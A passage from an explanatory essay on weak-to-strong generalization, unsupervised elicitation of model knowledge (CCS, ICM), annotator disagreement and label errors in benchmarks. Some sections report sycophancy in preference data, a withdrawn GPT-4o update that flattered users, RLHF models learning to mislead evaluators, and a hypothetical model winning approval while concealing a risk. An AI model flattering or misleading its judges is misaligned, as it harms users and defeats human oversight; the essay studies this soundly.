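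Li and Cai also prove that supervisors' disagreements reveal only how their errors differ, not any error they all share. If everyone in a group of annotators has the same misconception, hiring more annotators like them won't expose it. To find it, a researcher would need some labels known to be correct independently of what people believe.

### What pretraining contributes

Several recent theory papers try to explain where the student's advantage comes from. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat pretraining as a head start. In their mathematical model, the data have one dominant direction, which represents the main concept that pretraining extracts, and the task has a target direction. A large model without pretraining starts almost at right angles to the target and, on hard tasks, never gets much closer, even with gold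 labels. Pretraining can put the model close enough for weak labels to move it toward the target, but its improvement eventually stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Weak-to-strong training failed on the early versions, then fairly abruptly began to work on later ones.

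In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), pretraining gives the student the rough location of the relevant feature, and the weak labels identify it. The weak model's error again limits the accuracy that the theorem guarantees. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher while relying on its pretraining for hard ones that the teacher can't capture.

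These papers assume that pretraining provides features of the correct answer. Yao and colleagues make this explicit by measuring how well the dominant direction in the pretraining data aligns with the target. Where people are mostly right, a head start toward what they believe is also a head start toward the truth. Where they are mostly wrong, human text may lead the student toward the wrong answer. The mathematics would still describe an improvement in that case, but only if the gold labels contained the same mistake.

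Not all gains depend on pretraining, however. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks with random features, where the teacher is weaker because its network is narrower. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a limit on the number of training labels can by itself let a student outperform its teacher, even when both can learn the same set of functions.

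These students have read no human text, so recalling what people have said can't be the only way a student outperforms its teacher. But a misconception that millions of people share may not resemble the error of a narrow network, and the proofs don't show that a student would filter it out.

### The reply from computer vision

Burns and colleagues' experiment with AlexNet and the DINO image models is the best practical evidence that gains don't require leaked answers. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top, using the labels AlexNet gave to 40,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of categorized photographs. They tested the classifier on another 10,000 images.

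| DINO model used as the student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students recovered about half of the gap even though they saw no image labels in pretraining, so leaked labels can't explain the recovery. More likely, the DINO models had already learned to tell different kinds of objects apart, and AlexNet's labels were good enough to attach the right names to them. Language models might also learn much about a task's structure without having read the answers.

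The DINO models had no practice at predicting what people say, which removed one way for a student to arrive at human answers. But the experiment still scored students against human labels, so a student got credit for repeating any mistake in them. It also can't test how easily a model would imitate human supervisors, because the DINO models lacked that practice and AlexNet provided the labels they trained on.

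### When students would be pulled toward human error

A human prior does no harm on questions that people answer correctly. For it to pull a student toward human error, several conditions have to hold:

- **People make the same mistake in a predictable way.** Scattered slips don't have this effect.
- **The student can represent the mistake, and finds it at least as salient as the truth.** Pretraining on human text makes this plausible for common beliefs, though only experiments can show how often it happens.
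- **The training labels don't count against the mistake.** Labels based on independent truth would do so, and so would enough correctly labeled items that are similar to the mislabeled ones.
- **Training lets the mistake through.** If the mistake appears in the labels, the student has to train long enough to fit it. If people label only the items they are sure of and get them all right, the mistake can still appear on harder items, where the student's prior decides between the truth and what people would say.

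With a small model as the supervisor, the second condition is the least likely to hold, because the student wasn't pretrained on that model's mistakes. With human supervisors, all four conditions could hold for a widespread misconception. A standard weak-to-strong experiment would be unlikely to detect the problem, because the gold label would probably contain the misconception too, and a student that repeated it would get a higher PGR.

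## The case that strong models know more than human consensus and can report it

A language model trained on human text learns what people would say, but to predict that text well, it may also have to keep track of facts that individual writers get wrong. If so, the model already contains knowledge closer to the truth than any one writer's opinion, and researchers may be able to extract it without human labels. A strong student could then draw on something better than its human prior.

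### Why predicting text might require knowing the truth

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The essay *GPTs are predictors not imitators* gives the example of a list of products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model must factorize each product to predict the primes that follow. Much other text records outcomes, such as election results or laboratory measurements, which a model can't reliably predict just by knowing what people expected. The training task therefore doesn't limit a model to human ability. As one reply to the essay notes, however, we can't infer from this what a given model will learn.

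Mistakes also tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyzed news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events in the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore make better predictions about the next.

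Ravfogel and colleagues then trained very small language models on sequences of two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and their nationality. In a share *ρ* of the sequences both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. If there are many possible answers, a model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves

*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

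bits when it predicts the second fact. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half of the sequences are true. The models first memorized the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones.

In this experiment, though, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data, so a misconception repeated in most of the text would count as true. The result explains how a model could correct the mistakes of individual writers, but not how it could correct mistakes that most writers share.

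### Contrast-Consistent Search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth signal in existing models without using any labels to train the detector. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

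1. Answer each yes-or-no question both ways, which gives a pair of opposite statements.
2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each statement a probability of being true.

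If the probe gives the "yes" statement probability *p*⁺ and the "no" statement *p*⁻, training minimizes

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is low. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

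Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to favor neither option. A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' answers and that probe. The training loss for CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researchers reported the more accurate of the two readings.

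They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A model can evidently retain information that its answers don't reflect.

It is harder to tell whether that information is the truth or common opinion. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics, common sense and similar tasks, so the scores again mostly measured agreement with human judgment. Popular belief also satisfies both terms of the loss, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that even arbitrary features can satisfy both terms.

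### Telling the model's view from its view of people

Burns has proposed a way to separate what a superhuman model has concluded from what people would say. Such a model would probably contain only a few features that behave like truth, perhaps including one for each of these. Researchers could find one feature with a method like CCS, then search for another that is just as consistent but uncorrelated with the first. They would tell the two apart using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these, while the feature for the model's own conclusions should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

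People are often confident about things they get wrong, so the questions would have to be ones people have no opinion on. Researchers can choose such questions, but they would then have to trust that the feature they picked also holds on questions where people are confidently mistaken. Confidence may also be a poor guide. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods were about as confident on political value judgments as on math.

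The proposal also assumes that the model has its own view, separate from human opinion. Burns guesses that current models may represent only something like what a person would say is true, and that a separate view will appear in future, superhuman models.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep other people's beliefs separate from what they represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to rate claims that these figures believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning raised the ratings of these claims by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character in 98% of its answers about its identity. However,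 today's consensus and the truth agree about the ether, so the experiment can't show which of them the probe tracks.

Internal signals also seem most useful where people tend to be wrong. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that probes detected misconceptions far better than measures based on a model's outputs, but did no better on ordinary questions. These probes learned from labels, so someone had to know the right answers. However, 25 labeled examples gave most of the benefit in GPT-2, a small model. By contrast, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear probes don't capture reliable directions for truth.

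### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

The comparison of human and self-generated labels used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues that works with the model's answers instead of its activations. ICM searches for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model.

It scores a set of labels in two ways. To measure *mutual predictability*, it hides one label, shows the model all the other items with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

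*P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled items)

Here *D* is the labeled dataset, *x*ᵢ an item and *y*ᵢ its label. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model understands. However, giving every item the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a *consistency penalty*, *I*(*D*), which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same math problem. The full score is

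*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. A consistent labeling must mark exactly one claim in each pair as true, which leaves four possible labelings. One favors honesty and cheating, and another favors lying and correct code. In both, the labels in one pair don't help predict those in the other. Of the remaining two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that favors honesty and correct code.

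A thousand yes-or-no items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to check, so ICM improves its labels gradually:

1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Choose another item and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones. The item may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
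3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by some amount *δ*, accept it with probability *e*^(−*δ*/*T*). The value of *T* shrinks during the search, so harmful changes become less and less likely.
5. Fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or use them as examples in a prompt.

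### How close it came to the gold labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models. The table compares fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on labels from outside the model, and with a CCS probe.

| Task | What settles the gold label | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a math problem correct? | The known solution, with a model checking the steps | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
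| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | The benchmark's answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: which chatbot reply is better? | A majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Author gender: which blog post did a man write? | The bloggers' own statements | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The outside labels were gold labels on every task except Alpaca, where each came from a single person. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about a point of training on gold labels. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant because its questions target common misconceptions. The GSM8K result involves little human opinion, but most people don't share a false belief about grade-school arithmetic.

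Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA test leaked gold labels. Its consistency rule required answers with the same gold label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If a model rejects Rome because it knows Rome is a capital, the rule makes it reject the other three as well. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues report only moderately worse performance on TruthfulQA without the rule.

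The follow-up also suggests that much of ICM's procedure is unnecessary. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and with many gold-labeled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and keeping them consistent, closed 83% to 100%. Apparently the models could already do these tasks and mainly needed to see what the task was. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original ICM code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

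When the follow-up increased the training set from about 2,000 items to 30,000, the accuracy of models trained on gold labels rose by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or got worse. A large set of correct labels can teach a model something new, beyond the existing knowledge that elicitation can bring out.

### Alpaca and the majority vote

A model can predict a vote better than a person does without being a better judge of quality, so the ICM student's lead on Alpaca doesn't by itself show that models can surpass people. Suppose that on every item, four out of five people would choose the same reply. Leaving ties aside, a fifth person would match the vote of four others about 78% of the time. A model that always chose the more popular reply would match it about 97% of the time, even with no other information about the replies. A student trained on one person's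 label per item has to learn the popular choice from labels that sometimes go against it, whereas a model that can already predict popular taste doesn't. In the follow-up, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold-labeled examples.

Wen and colleagues' experiments with commercial models have a similar limitation. In the first version of their paper, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with ICM labels won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human labels. In the revised version, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants performed equally well on average, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Reward models judged both experiments, so the results show that ICM can replace many human preference labels, but not that its labels are closer to the truth.

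### Guessing a blogger's gender

The author-gender test has a better standard because its gold label is a recorded fact. Annotators scored 60% and the model scored 79.7%. A model that only predicted readers' guesses should have scored close to the annotators. This is good evidence that a language model can extract more information from a text than people can, and can report it without human labels.

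The result may be due more to the model than to ICM. Wen and colleagues measured about 65% accuracy when they asked the model directly, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75%, perhaps because they used a different prompt. By the second measurement, the model was already far more accurate than the annotators, and gold-labeled examples raised its accuracy only to about 78%.

The model fell short of this when Wen and colleagues prompted it with the annotators' labels, either because it adopted the annotators' way of judging the posts or because those labels were barely better than chance. The follow-up supports the second explanation, because examples with random labels also made the model significantly less accurate on this task than no examples. To find out whether the model had learned the annotators' mistakes, researchers would need to check whether it got the same posts wrong.

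Llama may also have seen the answers in pretraining. The blog collection is a widely used academic dataset, and Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data. Their main argument against contamination is that Llama scored close to chance on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca when asked directly. This is weak evidence because a few randomly labeled examples raised its scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA by 10 points or more, so its direct answers understated what it had learned. The argument also doesn't apply to the blog posts, on which direct answers were well above chance. A stronger test would use posts written after Llama's training data ended.

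Even without contamination, the blog test shows only that a model can fill a gap in human knowledge. People who score 60% at guessing an author's gender mostly don't know the answer, and there is no widely repeated false account of who wrote each post. Many authors in the pretraining text mention their own gender, so a model can learn how gender relates to writing style and subject matter. Correcting a common misconception could be much harder, because people hold it confidently and the text a model learns from may repeat it many times.

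### Coherent labels need not be true

ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it that "better" meant "mentions the sun", and ICM did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to describe the task, for example in a written set of principles, and check that the model had understood it.

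The sun preference is harmless because the failure is obvious. A shared human belief would be more troublesome, since it is salient and coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to predicting how people answer opinion surveys. On two survey datasets, ICM's labels beat less coherent labels of equal accuracy by about eight points. ICM therefore also works when the goal is to report what a group of people thinks, so a high coherence score doesn't show whether a model has reported an opinion or a fact.

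*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how pretraining supplies the supervision that labels would otherwise provide. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model, so a set is more coherent when its answers are more likely together. The theory predicts that maximizing coherence will succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the source of the answers counted as correct. But that source can be anything, including a population with mistaken beliefs. If the pretrained model approximates what people say better than it approximates the truth, maximizing coherence will favor what people say.

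One commenter on Wen and colleagues' paper says the cases that matter most are those where a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. Neither Alpaca nor the blog test is such a case, because on Alpaca the gold label is what people want to hear, and on the blog posts people had no firm belief for the model to contradict.

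## The case that some tasks have no truth beyond human judgment

For some tasks, it is hard to see what the right answer could be other than what people would say. If nearly every reader finds a film review positive, no measurement could show that it is really negative. Much the same seems true of whether a comment is offensive, whether an excuse is acceptable and which of two replies is more helpful. On this view, a student that learns only what people would say on these tasks has still learned the right answers.

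Researchers have long defined textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in terms of human judgment. ANLI, one of the 22 language tasks in the OpenAI experiments, is a textual inference task. Under an influential definition from 2006, one text implies another if a typical person who read the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, describe the goal as training models to draw the inferences that people draw in daily life, however ad hoc the process behind them. A human simulator would be the ideal model for this goal, although it would fail badly in the diamond vault.

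Aroyo and Welty (2015) take this view furthest in *Truth Is a Lie*, claiming that outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and has most to do with agreement. This is too strong, since whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how many people think so. But their evidence is about how people interpret sentences, where the claim is much more plausible.

### What a single label leaves out

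If human judgment is the target, a gold label ought to describe it accurately. A majority vote does this when people agree, but when they disagree it makes a narrow split look the same as a unanimous verdict.

Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The workers split between "treats" and "prevents" because this sentence suggests a relation without stating it, so their disagreement reflects the sentence's ambiguity.

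To keep this information, Aroyo and Welty treat the vote counts as a vector and score each relation by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the relation's axis. If eight workers choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", the vector (8, 6) has length 10, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. A majority label would record only "treats". When the workers are unanimous, the relation they chose scores 1. When Aroyo and Welty grade a model, they give less weight to its mistakes on unclear sentences.

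Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is mostly carelessness. They asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If people were making random errors around one true answer, the ratings should form a single hump. But 20% of the pairs had a substantial second hump, including one where the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Allowing for extra humps also generally improved predictions of held-out ratings. Most pairs had a single hump, however, so one label would have described them well enough.

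Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", where people do their best and still give different, plausible answers. She accepts a single gold label for questions like whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but not for whether a comment is toxic. The critique has since spread well beyond its early advocates. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from seven leading venues and called the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

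Discarding disagreement can even make the majority harder to predict. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 social media posts, each labeled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. One model learned the majority labels directly, while another learned to predict each annotator's labels and then took a vote among its 18 predictions. The second model matched the majority better, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3. This is probably because different people judged different posts, so the same phrase could count as hateful in one post and harmless in the next, while each annotator was more consistent. However, two other ways of modeling the annotators did worse than training on the majority labels, and results were mixed on a set of emotion-recognition tasks.

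Majority voting also determines whose judgment counts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research on tweets about gangs, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently than graduate students did. On an ordinary crowdsourcing platform, those annotators would be a small minority and would be outvoted.

### Two votes against one

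A recent dataset shows how much of a model's apparent error can come from disagreement among annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they split two to one on 34.1% of them.

The annotators were careful. They got at least 95% of the clear-cut test items right, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they gave the same answer 93% of the time. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%.

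Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested two Arabic language models they had fine-tuned on the majority labels, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which they only prompted. The models disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of the contested comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. By definition, one annotator in three also disagrees with the majority label on a contested comment. They conclude that the label on these comments records which side had two votes, and that a model couldn't be expected to recover it as a fact.

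In this dataset, a model that copied the judgment of one of the three annotators, chosen at random for each comment, would match the majority on only about 89% of comments. A model could beat that score just by predicting the popular answer, as with the Alpaca votes. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this can produce misleading reports of superhuman performance on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as whether eating a burrito counts as eating a sandwich.

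Some errors in the Arabic study don't fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modest dress as sexist, but in 23 of the 35 such cases that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined, the three annotators had unanimously labeled the advice not sexist. Whether the model was wrong in those 23 cases depends on whether sexism is anything beyond what these communities judge it to be, which can't be determined from the labels.

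Using probabilities as labels in weak-to-strong experiments doesn't restore the lost information. A supervisor's 0.7 reflects the model's own uncertainty, which needn't resemble disagreement among people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the two for BERT, an earlier language model, and found a poor match even on items where BERT chose the most popular answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga's models could barely distinguish comments that people disagreed about from those with unanimous labels.

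### Which weak-to-strong tasks have an independent answer

One way to sort the tasks is by whether nearly everyone could be wrong about the answer. This could happen with SciQ questions, because a misconception about the seasons is false however many people share it. Nearly everyone could also be wrong about the solution to a chess puzzle.

Sentiment has no truth beyond human judgment. A single reader can misread a sarcastic review, but only in the sense that other readers, or the same reader on a second look, would take it differently. The reviewer's own star rating would be a recorded fact, but SST-2 labels record how a passage comes across to readers. When a student outperforms its supervisor on SST-2, there is no truth beyond those human judgments that it might have missed.

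Moral philosophers disagree about whether moral truth exists beyond human judgment, so the status of ETHICS is disputed too. Its justice items define a reasonable excuse by human judgment. Someone who believes in moral facts would object that whole societies have been wrong, for example about slavery. The well-being items raise a different problem, because people who live through an event might disagree with people who only imagine it about how pleasant it is. ETHICS also leaves out most contested items, so it can't be used to test whether a student model handles disagreement well.

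Reward modeling mixes the two kinds of question. Labelers can differ on whether a reply's tone is pleasant without any of them being wrong, but a date in the reply is right or wrong whoever labels it. A single preference label combines such considerations without recording how much each one counted. The label also depends on who gives it. The OpenAI team that trained an early version of this system used about 40 contractors and warned that they didn't represent everyone the models would affect.

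Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, would reject this sorting, because they argue that people construct every ground truth, including those based on measurement. One of their examples is a well-known dataset that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers took the information from a field guide and classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. The label does reflect a human choice, as they argue, but that choice doesn't affect what happens to someone who eats the mushroom. A model that correctly identified one of the unknown mushrooms as edible would be marked wrong. The example is a good reason to examine how people made a label, but it also shows that a label can be wrong about a fact that doesn't depend on human judgment.

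For sentiment tasks, this view largely answers the objection that a high PGR only measures agreement with people. But it also means these tasks can't show whether a student would surpass human judgment, because surpassing it has no meaning there. Burns and colleagues report a median over all 22 language tasks, which combines tasks where surpassing human judgment is meaningful with tasks where it isn't.

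### When people learn more

So far, "human judgment" has meant the judgment people actually gave, but people often change their minds when they learn more. Suppose a labeler prefers the friendlier of two replies about headaches, then learns that it recommends a drug that is dangerous to combine with the user's other medicine. The labeler would probably say the first judgment was wrong even when they made it. So even where human judgment is the target, people can get it wrong by their own standards.

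Preference data contain at least one systematic mistake of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. A reply's agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. In a separate test, people usually chose a truthful correction of a misconception over a well-written reply that endorsed it, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Few would have chosen the false reply if they had known it was false.

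In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training models on human approval made people more likely to accept the models' wrong answers to reading and programming questions, which they had only a few minutes to check. A reward model that predicted those approvals perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong answers people accepted.

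Defining the target as what people would say if they were fully informed helps with the drug example, but more information doesn't always make people agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected disagreement to shrink when raters saw more context, but the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts may explain part of the increase, but sentences and paragraphs also produced more genuine splits among raters than single words did.

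Knowledge can also lead people to answer a different question from the one asked. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences says that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the sentence as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this was true. The crowd workers, who mostly didn't know, read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. For a task about what the text says, the less informed judgment was better. Anyone defining an informed target must therefore specify which information is relevant and allow for disagreement among informed people.

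### What each target implies for oversight

If the target is the judgment people actually give, a model that predicts that judgment better is better by definition. This is reasonable for a model that sorts film reviews, where only the reader's reaction matters, but not for one that gives medical advice. If a medical model has much more knowledge than the person judging it, a recommendation that risks a dangerous drug interaction still counts as a success when it looks good to the judge. The model isn't rewarded for mentioning the interaction, and it can use its extra knowledge to find whatever wins approval.

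If the target is informed judgment, the system has to report the facts that bear on the decision, which is the direct translator's job, and people then decide how much those facts matter to them. People remain the authority on how much the facts matter, but the system may be more accurate about the facts themselves than anyone. A task that seemed to be only about preferences therefore also includes questions whose answers don't depend on human judgment.

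A weak-to-strong experiment could test this. People would label a set of replies, then learn what was wrong with each one and label them again. Researchers would train the student on the first labels and grade it against the second. A student that only imitated its supervisors would reproduce their first impressions and lose points wherever the labels had changed. The information about what was wrong would have to come from a source other than the student, because a system that chooses what its judges learn can influence their conclusions.

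## How often gold labels are wrong, and what their errors do to the score

In one problem from SciBench, a collection of university science problems, event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has a probability of 0.5, and the probability that at least one of them happens is 0.9. The task is to find the probability that both happen. The gold label is 0.9, which is impossible because A and B can't both happen more often than B happens. The right answer is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. A language model gave that answer in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026), but it counts as a mistake when scored against the gold label.

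Whoever entered 0.9 probably copied the wrong number, and few people would repeat that slip. Other wrong labels come from mistakes that many people make. The two kinds of error affect PGR very differently, so we can't judge how far to trust the score from the error rate alone.

### How auditors find wrong labels

Rechecking a whole dataset by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a model to choose which items people should look at again. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten popular test sets of images, text and audio:

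1. A model estimated the probability of each possible label for items outside its training data.
2. An algorithm used these estimates to work out which classes people tend to confuse, such as tigers and cheetahs, and flagged the items whose labels looked least likely.
3. Five crowd workers examined each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. If fewer than three accepted the existing label, it counted as an error.

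The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. The resulting error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet.

These figures are minimums because nobody rechecked the unflagged items. When experts examined a sample of ImageNet that included unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which brings the estimate for ImageNet close to 20%. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers had spent five. However, in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the picture showed two things and the label named only one.

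Estimates also depend on how carefully workers check the labels. Northcutt and colleagues counted 725 errors among 25,000 IMDB film reviews, but for 552 of them the workers couldn't agree on the correct label. After noticing that some workers in such checks spent too little time to have read the text, Chong, Hong and Manning repeated the IMDB check with stricter controls (*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2022). The number of reviews without an agreed label fell to 358, while the number with a clear replacement label hardly changed, rising from 173 to 183, or 0.7% of the dataset.

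Crowd workers usually confirm a wrong label that reflects a common misconception, so audits that rely on them find careless errors much more reliably than systematic ones.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had experts make the final decision on which labels were wrong. The task in all four of their datasets is to judge whether one text is consistent with another, for example whether a summary is faithful to an article. Four language models, each with four prompts, labeled 160 items from each dataset. Two experts then relabeled every item on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing that answer or the original label. The researchers found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the original labels that differed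 from their answer were wrong.

This method can't find mistakes shared by the models and the original annotators, because the experts reviewed only items on which the two disagreed. It also favors the models, since every correction replaces the original label with the models' answer.

### Audits of the weak-to-strong datasets

Nahum and colleagues checked four datasets, including PAWS, in which the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. PAWS is also one of the 22 language tasks in the OpenAI experiments, and researchers have rechecked at least three of the other 21.

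BoolQ pairs yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. In *BoolQ* (2019), Clark, Lee and colleagues answered a sample of the questions themselves and compared their answers with the annotators'. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), five annotators answered another sample without seeing the original labels. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all of HellaSwag's validation items and compared some of its judgments with people's. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* reports a new vote on Social IQa questions.

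| Dataset | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 160 | 6.2% wrong |
| BoolQ, checked by its authors | 110 | 4.5% wrong, 5.5% debatable |
| BoolQ, checked by five annotators | About 250 | Majority reversed 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.1% wrong, 8.0% with several correct endings |
| Social IQa | 125 | New majority differed on up to 13% |

Clear errors seem to affect roughly 1% to 7% of the labels in PAWS, BoolQ and HellaSwag, though most of these estimates come from small samples. The HellaSwag figure may be too low, because the auditors told Gemini which ending was supposed to be correct. SciQ doesn't seem to have had a comparable audit. One would be useful because SciQ's answers rest on measurements, so it could show where the question writers were mistaken about the world.

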